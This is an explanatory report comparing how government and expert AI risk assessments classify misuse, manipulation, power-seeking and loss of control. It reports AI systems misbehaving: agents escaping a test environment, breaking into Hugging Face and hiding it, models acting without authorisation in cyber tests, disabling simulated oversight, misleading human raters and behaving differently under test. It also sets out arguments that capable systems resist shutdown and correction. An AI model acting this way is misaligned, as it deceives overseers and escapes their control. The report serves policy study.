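# How government AI risk assessments classify catastrophic misuse, manipulation and power-seeking

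## What official AI risk assessments are and how they sort risks

An official AI risk assessment is a document in which a government, or a body working for one, sets out how AI could cause harm and which harms deserve attention first. Examples include a report that the US State Department commissioned, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), several US statutes, British government assessments, Chinese assessments, and the work of a UN scientific panel. Most cover general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, and especially frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time.

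These documents use many of the same terms but disagree about the risks. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British members of parliament, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Even "catastrophic risk" has no fixed meaning beyond a risk of very large-scale harm, because each document sets a different threshold. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from who wrote each document, what it was for and how it sorts the risks.

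### Who writes them and what force they have

A commissioned report is one that a government pays outside researchers to write. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of threats to human civilisation. They commissioned it from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Although the Act required the assessment, the report's findings are not binding. A disclaimer at the front separates them from official departmental opinion, and news stories that present such a report as a US government warning are mistaken.

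An expert synthesis has wider backing but no more legal force. World leaders mandated the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel. Governments supplied many reviewers with different interests, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text. They make no policy recommendations and state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments or any individual writer.

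On 1 July, the United Nations (2026) presented the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI as the work of independent scientists from every region. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it understands or secures that independence.

A government is responsible for the contents of any assessment it writes itself, such as Britain's National Risk Register, which compares dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. But government assessments do not always follow a sound method. US agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to submit AI risk assessments for their sectors by January 2024, and all of them did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none had fully carried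 out the six activities that form the basis of a sound assessment.

Statutes are legally binding, while codes fall somewhere between statutes and advice. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, and the *Code of Practice* describes in detail how to meet those duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may decline to sign and show compliance some other way. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but a company that signs commits to proceed with a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable. Rewording the Code can therefore change what a company has to do before a release, unlike rewording the RAND report.

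### Hazard, threat model, likelihood and severity

A hazard is a source of possible harm. If a chatbot helps a criminal write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the chatbot's help is the hazard. The harm comes several steps later, when the ransomware shuts down a hospital and patients go untreated. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk modelling" to mean laying out the causal steps from hazard to harm, then estimating how likely and how damaging each path is.

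When someone intends the harm, the account of those steps is called a threat model. It names the attacker, the attacker's means, the target and the route. For example, a small gang with a chatbot subscription might attack a hospital through a deceptive email to a clerk and an unpatched server, when nobody has tested the hospital's backups. Touzet and colleagues use the term only for cases with an adversary, while Bengio and colleagues also apply it to vulnerabilities in general. The Code uses "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

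*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international safety standards in defining risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 deaths and a certainty of ten deaths both come to ten expected deaths, yet few governments would plan for them in the same way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. Britain's register plots impact and likelihood on separate axes instead of multiplying them.

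Severity is hard to put on one scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts estimated harms over five years, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten areas ranging from physical injury to democratic norms. The researchers acknowledged that comparing areas requires difficult judgements, such as how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. The Code lets companies give their estimates as a word such as "critical", a cell in a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros, so two companies can both comply and still produce estimates that can't be compared.

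### The same hospital in different boxes

If the ransomware attack closes the hospital for a week, how an assessment classifies the event depends on which of three sorting methods it uses.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause into malicious use (a person deliberately using AI to cause harm, usually called "misuse" elsewhere), malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment across society. The ransomware attack is malicious use. If an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human intervention, caused the same ward closures by deleting the hospital's records by mistake, that would be a malfunction. If the wards closed because staff had relied on AI for so long that they could no longer run them without it, the closure would look more like a systemic risk.

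Sorting by capability starts from what the model can do. The Code's "cyber offence" category covers models that make large-scale, sophisticated attacks markedly easier or more damaging, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The gang's chatbot belongs there if it gives that much help. The other three risks that companies must always assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control fits the scheme poorly because it is an outcome, not a capability. EU law also uses "systemic risk" as the umbrella term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* includes disruption of critical sectors, so a wave of hospital attacks could be classed as a systemic risk under EU law and as malicious use in the *International AI Safety Report*.

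Congress sorted risks by the size of the harm in the 2022 Act. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the Act's definitions, under which an existential risk could end in human extinction and a global catastrophic risk could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. The closure of one hospital falls far short of both definitions, and the closure of every hospital in a mid-sized country probably would too. An event that clearly qualifies under the first two methods can therefore be excluded under this third one. If an assessment leaves such an event out, the reason may be the size of harm it was meant to cover rather than a judgement that the danger is small.

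### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Sorting risks by capability leaves out propensity, which matters a great deal for some risks. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the difference with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A system that can do this arithmetic perfectly will still choose badly if it is reckless or too timid, and an arithmetic test would not reveal the problem.

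In misuse, a person supplies the intention, so the main questions are what the model can do and whether it will comply. Loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, depends much more on the system's own tendencies. The Code therefore puts the ability to evade human oversight on a list of capabilities and power-seeking on a separate list of propensities. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence, or resisting shutdown, beyond what a task was meant to allow. A third list covers circumstances such as access to tools and the number of users.

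Methods for measuring propensities are new. Romero and colleagues produced test questions for 28 propensities, including need for power. One language model wrote the questions and recorded which range on a seven-step scale each should detect. A second model, given only the question and a scoring guide, chose exactly the same range for 30.5% of 8,374 questions and came within one step at both ends of the range for 83.2%. This comparison checks the questions themselves, before anyone uses them to measure an AI system.

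### Five grades of evidence

Evidence about AI risk comes from very different sources, and it helps to grade it by how directly it relates to real harm. The grade doesn't measure how well the work was done, so a careful laboratory test can be worth more than a badly recorded accident.

| Grade | Everyday example | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | A crash injures two people | That the harm occurs, and by what route | How common it is, unless someone keeps a systematic count |
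| Incident without serious harm | Brakes fail in an empty car park | That the failure can occur | How bad the next one would be |
| Experiment on people | Volunteers drive a simulator with and without a phone | How much difference the phone makes to those people at that task | How drivers behave when nobody is watching |
| Test of a model | A mechanic measures braking distance on a track | What the machine does under test conditions | How likely a crash is |
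| Expert judgement or theory | Engineers estimate how an unbuilt car will handle ice | Which outcomes are plausible enough to investigate | Whether the estimate is right |

Documented harm is the strongest grade, but the evidence behind it still has gaps. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams and blackmail well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. A recorded case also doesn't show whether the criminal would have succeeded without AI.

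The Code uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have led to a serious incident but did not. Rough describes a case from the summer of 2026 that went further. During an internal evaluation, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. The harm was far below any definition of catastrophe. The case shows that agents can do these things, but how much damage a worse case would do remains a matter of inference.

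The usual experiment on people is an uplift study. Uplift is how much AI improves a person's ability to do something harmful, beyond what they could do with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers give one group an AI system and the other only existing tools, such as the internet. This is the most direct way to learn whether the AI made a difference. But ethics boards will not let volunteers attack a real target such as a working hospital, so researchers have to study a safer substitute. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* adds that an uplift study can measure only systems that already exist.

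Assessments rely heavily on tests of models, which are plentiful and cost little to run. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and what happens in use. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Testers who find no dangerous behaviour may have had too little time or access.

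Risk assessments use expert judgement for what nobody can yet observe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a structured way to do this. Experts look at a benchmark task, infer what else a model that can solve it could do, and estimate how much that would help an attacker. Each expert writes down estimates individually before a second round, under a protocol meant to curb overconfidence. This makes the estimates more disciplined, but they are still guesses, and experts are scarce. In the cyber risk study, human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The researchers used language models in place of experts for the other scenarios, so those estimates deserve less weight.

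The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess risks from future capabilities. This creates a choice between acting early and waiting for proof, which they call the "evidence dilemma".

### Why a test score is not a probability

Touzet and colleagues object that most published risk estimates stop at measuring capabilities, which are only an input to a risk estimate. In the hospital case, suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot raises a gang's chance of success from 2% to 4%. That means ten more successful attacks a year if 500 gangs try annually, but only one more per decade if five do. Testing the chatbot can't establish how many gangs there are, whether they would choose hospitals, or whether the backups work. Analysts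 also can't always multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent, because a tool that helps with one step may help with all of them.

Regulators still use capabilities because they have nothing better. Koessler and colleagues think that thresholds should ideally be limits on risk itself, but they consider current risk estimates too unreliable for that. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The Code takes a similar approach. For the four mandatory risks, companies must define tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. Crossing such a threshold triggers a duty, but it doesn't mean that anyone has calculated the chance of a disaster.

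Past frequency, the usual alternative, is not available either. Willis and colleagues can say that an asteroid about three kilometres across strikes roughly every ten million years, and that a supereruption occurs roughly every 15,000, because even such rare events leave traces in rock. For AI, they found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only an annual probability above about 26%. Ruling out an annual probability of one in a thousand would take some 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

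Other industries set numerical limits on very rare events. US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, a rate engineers can estimate by combining the known failure rates of parts. Touzet and colleagues point out that an AI model has no such parts, because its inner workings come from training and are not designed piece by piece. Some experts at a 2025 workshop, summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, raised the shortage of past incidents as a further obstacle. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair argument for starting work on the numbers, but it does not make today's numbers reliable. Estimates can vary widely when the danger depends on human decisions. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the chance of nuclear war this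 century that range from negligible to more than 80%, and their summary table gives no figure for AI.

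## The report commissioned by the US State Department: weaponisation and loss of control

On 11 March 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials on AI, published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan it had written under contract to the State Department. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) argues that advanced AI creates catastrophic national security risks of two kinds, weaponisation and loss of control, and that the US government has to intervene. Unlike the RAND report from the same year, it includes probabilities for an AI catastrophe. News stories led with the worst case, an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

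### Why a weapons bureau asked about AI

Two of the authors, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began briefing US officials on AI in 2021. Officials often agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year the brothers found a receptive audience in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and has teams responsible for emerging technologies. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The department did not respond when TIME asked what it had decided.

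The report takes its vocabulary from arms control, including "WMD-like" risks (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction), the "proliferation" of models, and "breakout timelines", nuclear experts' term for the time a country needs to make enough material for a bomb. Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risk much more loosely, to mean catastrophic events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction", with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in dollars.

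A disclaimer on the report's first page states that the authors are responsible for the contents and that their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN, as Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*.

### Six examples in two categories

*Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a companion document that Gladstone submitted in November 2023, reviews the technology and separates the risks of intentional use from those of unintended consequences. Weaponisation is an intentional use, so it is close to what other assessments call misuse. Loss of control is an unintended consequence, which the action plan defines as a future system becoming so capable that "it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The plan attributes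 this to alignment failure, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended.

| Example | Category | Catastrophe the authors describe | Evidence they give | Grade of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Weaponisation | A typed command that crashes the power grid | Models that write code well; some AI-assisted malware | Tests of models; incidents |
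| Mass disinformation | Weaponisation | Collapse of trust in institutions | AI-assisted interference in elections | Incidents of unknown effect |
| Weaponised robots | Weaponisation | Attacks by drone swarms | Language models that plan a robot's actions | Tests of models |
| Psychological manipulation | Weaponisation | Confusion in military command | Emotional dependence on chatbots; fraud with cloned voices | Documented harm to individuals |
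| Biological and material sciences | Weaponisation | Pathogens that target people by race; new types of weapon | Language models adapted for chemical synthesis | Tests of models |
| Power-seeking systems | Loss of control | Advanced systems that nobody can control | Simple agents in simulations; mathematical arguments | Tests of models; theory |

The grades apply only to the evidence in the fourth column. The catastrophes in the third column all rest on expert judgement, and the gap between the two can be enormous. In the power grid example, a user types "Execute an untraceable cyberattack to crash the North American electrical grid". GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, a disruption some 10,000 times greater than that of any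 grid cyberattack on record. The analysis found no single narrow technical bottleneck, and the main obstacle appears to be operational, so a model's coding ability is a poor guide to whether such an attack is near.

The report cites evidence that language models could act as planners for robots, and that software for connecting models to tools was freely available. The largest models don't fit on a drone, so the report suggests that they could be compressed or could send the drone instructions over a mobile network. It also says that no robust defence against drone swarms yet existed. This weapon design is plausible, but the report cites no attack that used it. RAND researchers later examined the national security risk of a more advanced combination, agile robots with human-level general-purpose AI.

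The biological example has some outside support. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reported that in the same month a separate State Department advisory board concluded that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development". This conclusion is also expert judgement, and it is more modest than Harris and colleagues' claim that pathogens that target people by race are "conceivable".

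The categories of disinformation and manipulation overlap. A chatbot that persuades vulnerable people to do something dangerous appears under disinformation, while emotional dependence on a chatbot appears under manipulation. Emotional dependence fits badly in a category for weapons, because a lonely user can become dependent without anyone intending it. The survey also lists a kind of weaponisation that CNN's summary left out: using AI to find ways round export controls, for example by building restricted nuclear or computing technology from unrestricted materials. This may have been one of the most relevant items for a nonproliferation bureau.

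### Why these two categories came first

Harris and colleagues give five reasons for putting weaponisation and alignment failure ahead of other risks. They argue that both were already happening and that current training methods would probably produce more alignment failure. They also argue that measures against these two risks would reduce others, and that alignment gives rival countries a reason to cooperate, because a system that nobody can control endangers its builders too. The last two are sensible reasons for choosing a policy target, but they are not evidence of how likely or severe the risks are.

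The claim that alignment failure was "already happening" also depends on a broad meaning of the term. One of the report's examples is a chatbot that writes unnecessarily long answers because its training rewarded length. The report forecasts that the same kind of failure could become catastrophic in a more capable system.

Accidents, attacks on AI systems and the gradual handover of economic decisions to machines all fell outside the top two risks. The categories are hard to separate. The survey lists a hedge fund's trading system that bets on a disaster and then causes it both as an accident and as an alignment failure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares many of the concerns in the report, objects to where it draws the boundary around loss of control. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), he expects competition to push people into deliberately giving AI systems power, even if the systems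 do exactly what their owners want. The action plan's definition of loss of control excludes this possibility.

### The argument that capable systems seek power

The theoretical argument starts with a system that is very good at achieving some goal. If someone switches it off, it can't achieve the goal, so it has a reason to prevent that. More money or computing power would help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire them. If someone gives it a new goal, the present one will go unmet, so it has a reason to resist the change. Harris and colleagues stress that none of this requires human drives or emotions. All three behaviours preserve "optionality", which means keeping as many future choices open as possible.

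The action plan cites a 2019 mathematical paper on this idea, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, a robot at a fork can turn left into a single room, where it must stop, or right into a corridor with three rooms. If its goal is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, turning right is the better choice in three cases out of four. However, the mathematics describes systems that choose perfectly, and training doesn't guarantee that real systems will.

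The survey reports experiments in which simple agents in simulated environments learned to move towards positions with more options. It also describes training failures of a different kind. In one, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay in the same part of the map. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, human raters were supposed to reward a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, but the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the ball so that it only seemed to grasp it. These failures are good evidence that a system can learn the wrong goal or mislead its raters, but weak evidence that it will resist shutdown.

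The authors go much further when they write that a system which prevents its own shutdown, resists correction and gathers resources without limit "will necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction". This claim assumes the behaviour that sceptics dispute. The action plan is more careful. Krietzberg (2024), who read the full text for the news site TheStreet, reports in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that it contains an admission that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave dangerously. The authors define AGI as a system that outperforms people in all economically and strategically relevant domains. They add that there is also no evidence it will behave safely, and that their theoretical arguments, guided by experiments on weaker systems, have "significant limitations".

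Part of this argument, previously theoretical, now has some direct evidence from less capable systems. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions their models took during tests of cyber capabilities. These incidents fall far short of a system escaping all human efforts to contain it.

### The interviews and the estimates of 4% to 20%

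Over thirteen months the authors spoke to more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud computing companies, security experts, safety researchers, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. Such a broad range of interviews helps identify what people worry about, but it doesn't show how common each worry is, because the authors chose whom to approach rather than sampling at random.

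Jeremie Harris defended the selection in an interview for GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*. He said the team had sought out "all of the key pockets of informed opinion", including sceptics of AI risk, and had spoken to executives and researchers as well as safety staff. At workshops, government experts on weapons of mass destruction had also tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations. These consultations answer the charge that Gladstone listened only to people who already agreed with it.

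The report relies heavily on anonymous quotations. One employee of a well-known AI company feared that a particular next-generation model could "break democracy" through its persuasive abilities if the company released it openly. A co-author of the report told TIME that concern inside the companies was "difficult to overstate" (Perrigo, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, 2024). Mowshowitz believes the general picture but thinks the report should not persuade an informed sceptic, because a reader could assume that three worrying accounts of poor safeguards came from the three most worried people out of 200. He wanted to know what percentage of interviewees thought their own company was unprepared.

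The probability estimates have an even narrower base. The report's team privately asked technical staff at leading AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. According to Krietzberg, Edouard Harris later wrote that the team had asked only "5-10" people. Harris called the 20% figure "slightly more anomalous" but said that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case. The report describes the estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias.

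The question was also vague. Mowshowitz points out that a national election can have global and irreversible effects, so an AI system that changed the result might count. He would have called 4% to 20% far too high for human extinction within a year. For a catastrophe as Anthropic defined it, which he recalls as at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, his own estimate was near the bottom of the range. A year without such an event hardly helps to choose between the estimates, because it had a 96% chance if the lowest estimate was right and an 80% chance if the highest was.

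Fortune cites a larger 2022 survey of machine learning researchers whose results sound similar, but its questions concerned a far worse outcome and had no one-year limit. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Better evidence of widespread concern inside the companies came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Employees chose whether to sign, so the letter doesn't show what share of staff agree.

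### Limits on training and open models

Gladstone proposed that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power and create an agency to license the most advanced AI development. It also urged the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

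An example in the plan aims for a breakout timeline of 18 months, meaning that someone starting from scratch would need at least that long to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ a second over 18 months. If a top chip of 2024 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 1,100 chips could complete the training in that time. On these rough figures, the authorities would have to keep track of fairly small data centres to meet the 18-month target.

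The plan also contains a table of computing thresholds. Its highest tier, for models too dangerous to develop for now, covers training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a threshold GPT-4 had already passed. Mowshowitz thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic limit for a ban. A co-author replied that the numbers were all examples of how to calculate consistent thresholds, and that a regulator would have to set the real ones because the field changes so quickly. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. The reply shows that Gladstone did not want to outlaw GPT-4, but Gladstone still recommends outlawing training above some limit.

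Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt such a limit. US policy at the time used computing thresholds to trigger reporting and other requirements, but didn't make any training run illegal. Allen also asked whether a ban on open models would send developers to Europe. Edouard Harris called the proposed ban an "extremely challenging recommendation" and said the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives. He argued that a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, and that removing the model's safeguards is cheap. The survey cites experiments in which further training accidentally removed safeguards, using less than a dollar's worth of computing.

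Other critics thought the focus on AGI was a mistake. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" as well as real threats. He expected AGI to be a long way off and wanted attention given to bias and deepfakes, but he supported the recommendations on securing AI companies and their supply chains. The authors respond to the complaint about distraction by arguing that governments can deal with present and catastrophic harms at the same time.

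Gladstone also had a financial interest in the plan, because it sells briefings to officials and the plan recommends heavy spending on educating officials about AI. Mark Beall, the third author, left the company to found a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out. These interests don't refute the argument, but they matter more than usual because outsiders can't check the private interviews.

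### What US policy has taken up since

The Biden White House responded by pointing to its existing executive order on AI and urging Congress to legislate. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contradicted Gladstone's central proposals. It promised to remove regulations and encouraged open-source AI, according to the summary in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. But it also backed evaluations of AI systems, national security assessments, biosecurity measures and research into how models work.

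Some details resemble Gladstone's milder recommendations. The 2025 plan set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, much as Gladstone had wanted an "AI Observatory" to monitor developments and share what it learned. The overlap is poor evidence of Gladstone's influence, however, because other groups had recommended similar things. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the centre as something his organisation had called for, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a non-profit, saw many of the issues it had raised reflected in the administration's orders.

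In a Gladstone AI press release, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credits the team with bringing the department's leaders up to speed on advanced AI. Gladstone selected this praise, and it concerns the team's briefings, some of them given before ChatGPT's release, rather than the effect of the report. The nonproliferation bureau, which ordered the report, has meanwhile been part of a wider reorganisation. In March 2026 DiNanno (2026), the State Department official in charge of arms control and international security, told the Senate that his group had grown from three bureaus, including the nonproliferation bureau, to five.

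Gladstone's more drastic proposals included emergency powers for dangerous AI incidents and an International AI Agency. Similar ideas returned to the debate two years later, in the summer of 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a bipartisan bill raised the possibility of government intervention to shut down dangerous AI systems, and leading scientists called for a new international body to coordinate the containment of AI risks.

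## The International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, sorts eight risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Unlike the definitions Congress wrote in 2022, these categories have no minimum size of harm, so they include both a voice-cloning scam that takes one family's savings and human extinction.

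### Who writes it and who checks it

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and is ultimately responsible for it. He and his team published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), in May 2024 and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), in January 2025. The field was moving too quickly for one publication a year, so they added two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

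More than 30 people write the text. Subject specialists read the early drafts, and then a consolidated draft goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Panel members give only technical feedback. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The previous panel had nominees from the same 29 nations and the United States, which nominated a Department of Commerce official in 2025. The United States produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 but no longer has a nominee, although American researchers still write for the report and advise its chair.

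The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies, but it does describe policy choices. For example, anyone can download most of the AI tools that biologists use, and the report, without taking a side, sets out the choice between restricting such tools and supporting their development. This restraint probably makes it easier for governments with very different AI policies to back the report. The report also states that including a risk does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response.

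### The eight risks

Four of the eight risks come under malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The first covers fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Warning labels on AI-generated videos help only a little. In one study, they raised the share that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%.

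The malfunctions category covers reliability challenges and loss of control. Reliability failures include invented legal precedents, faulty code and bad medical advice. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. An AI agent may act on a similar mistake before anyone can step in, and in a group of agents, one's error can spread to the others.

The systemic risks are labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. National studies from the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of early-career workers had fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers held steady or grew. Economists disagree about future effects on employment, largely because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people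 and whether new kinds of work will appear.

Autonomy here means being able to set goals that reflect one's own values and act on them. One worry is that people lose skills when they hand tasks over to machines. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Another worry is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output despite contrary evidence. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort.

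The table applies the five grades of evidence from the first section to the eight risks, using the evidence in the 2026 edition.

| Risk | Category | Highest grade of evidence | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Malicious use | Documented harm | Executives who sent millions to impostors | How often it happens |
| Influence and manipulation | Malicious use | Experiments on people; some documented harm to individuals | Conversations with AI that shifted people's stated beliefs | How large the effect is outside the laboratory |
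| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Documented harm | Criminal and state-linked groups using AI in real operations | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe |
| Biological and chemical risks | Malicious use | Experiments on people, with mixed results | AI help with harmless substitutes for weapons work | Whether the help would carry over to a real weapon |
| Reliability challenges | Malfunctions | Documented harm | Misdiagnoses and errors in legal briefs | How reliable agents are in everyday use |
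| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Tests of models; theory | Models that disabled simulated oversight | Whether such behaviour would grow into loss of control |
| Labour market impacts | Systemic risks | Documented harm to some groups | Freelance writers' earnings fell after ChatGPT's release | How much AI caused, and whether it will spread |
| Risks to human autonomy | Systemic risks | Experiments on people | AI errors that people left uncorrected | Whether the effects last |

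The grades fit labour markets poorly, because economists work from employment records rather than incidents or laboratory tests. For the other risks, the evidence tends to be weakest where the possible harm is greatest. Fraud and bad medical advice have already harmed people, but the case for a biological or loss-of-control catastrophe depends on proxy measures, tests and argument.

Much of the cyber evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how criminals use their models but also have a commercial interest in how the public understands the problem. The report marks a source with an asterisk if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint and at least half its authors work for an AI company. Many sources in the cyber section are marked this way.

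### What follows from each placement

The International AI Safety Report puts manipulation under malicious use, which makes sense for scammers and governments that run fake accounts. The category fits companion apps less well, because the developers of these chatbots, which are designed for emotional attachment, may foster dependence simply by trying to keep people engaged. The report still discusses such unintended effects in its manipulation section and returns to them under autonomy. It also lists persuasion among the capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, so the evidence on manipulation is spread across three parts of the report.

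The remedies also differ. A company can close a propagandist's account, but this does not address the harm from an app that works as its maker intended. For over-reliance, the autonomy section discusses education and "reliance drills", which an organisation can use to monitor whether its staff depend too heavily on AI.

The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, which treats it mainly as an engineering fault. But the report also considers the possibility that someone deliberately directs a system to undermine human control, either out of malice or in the belief that reducing human control is right. The malicious case would also count as malicious use under the report's own definition, and the report acknowledges that its categories overlap. A policymaker who treated loss of control purely as an engineering problem would overlook people who might cause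 it deliberately.

Human autonomy belongs under systemic risks because small effects on individuals add up when hundreds of millions of people use the same products. OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, since people who were already ill may use it more.

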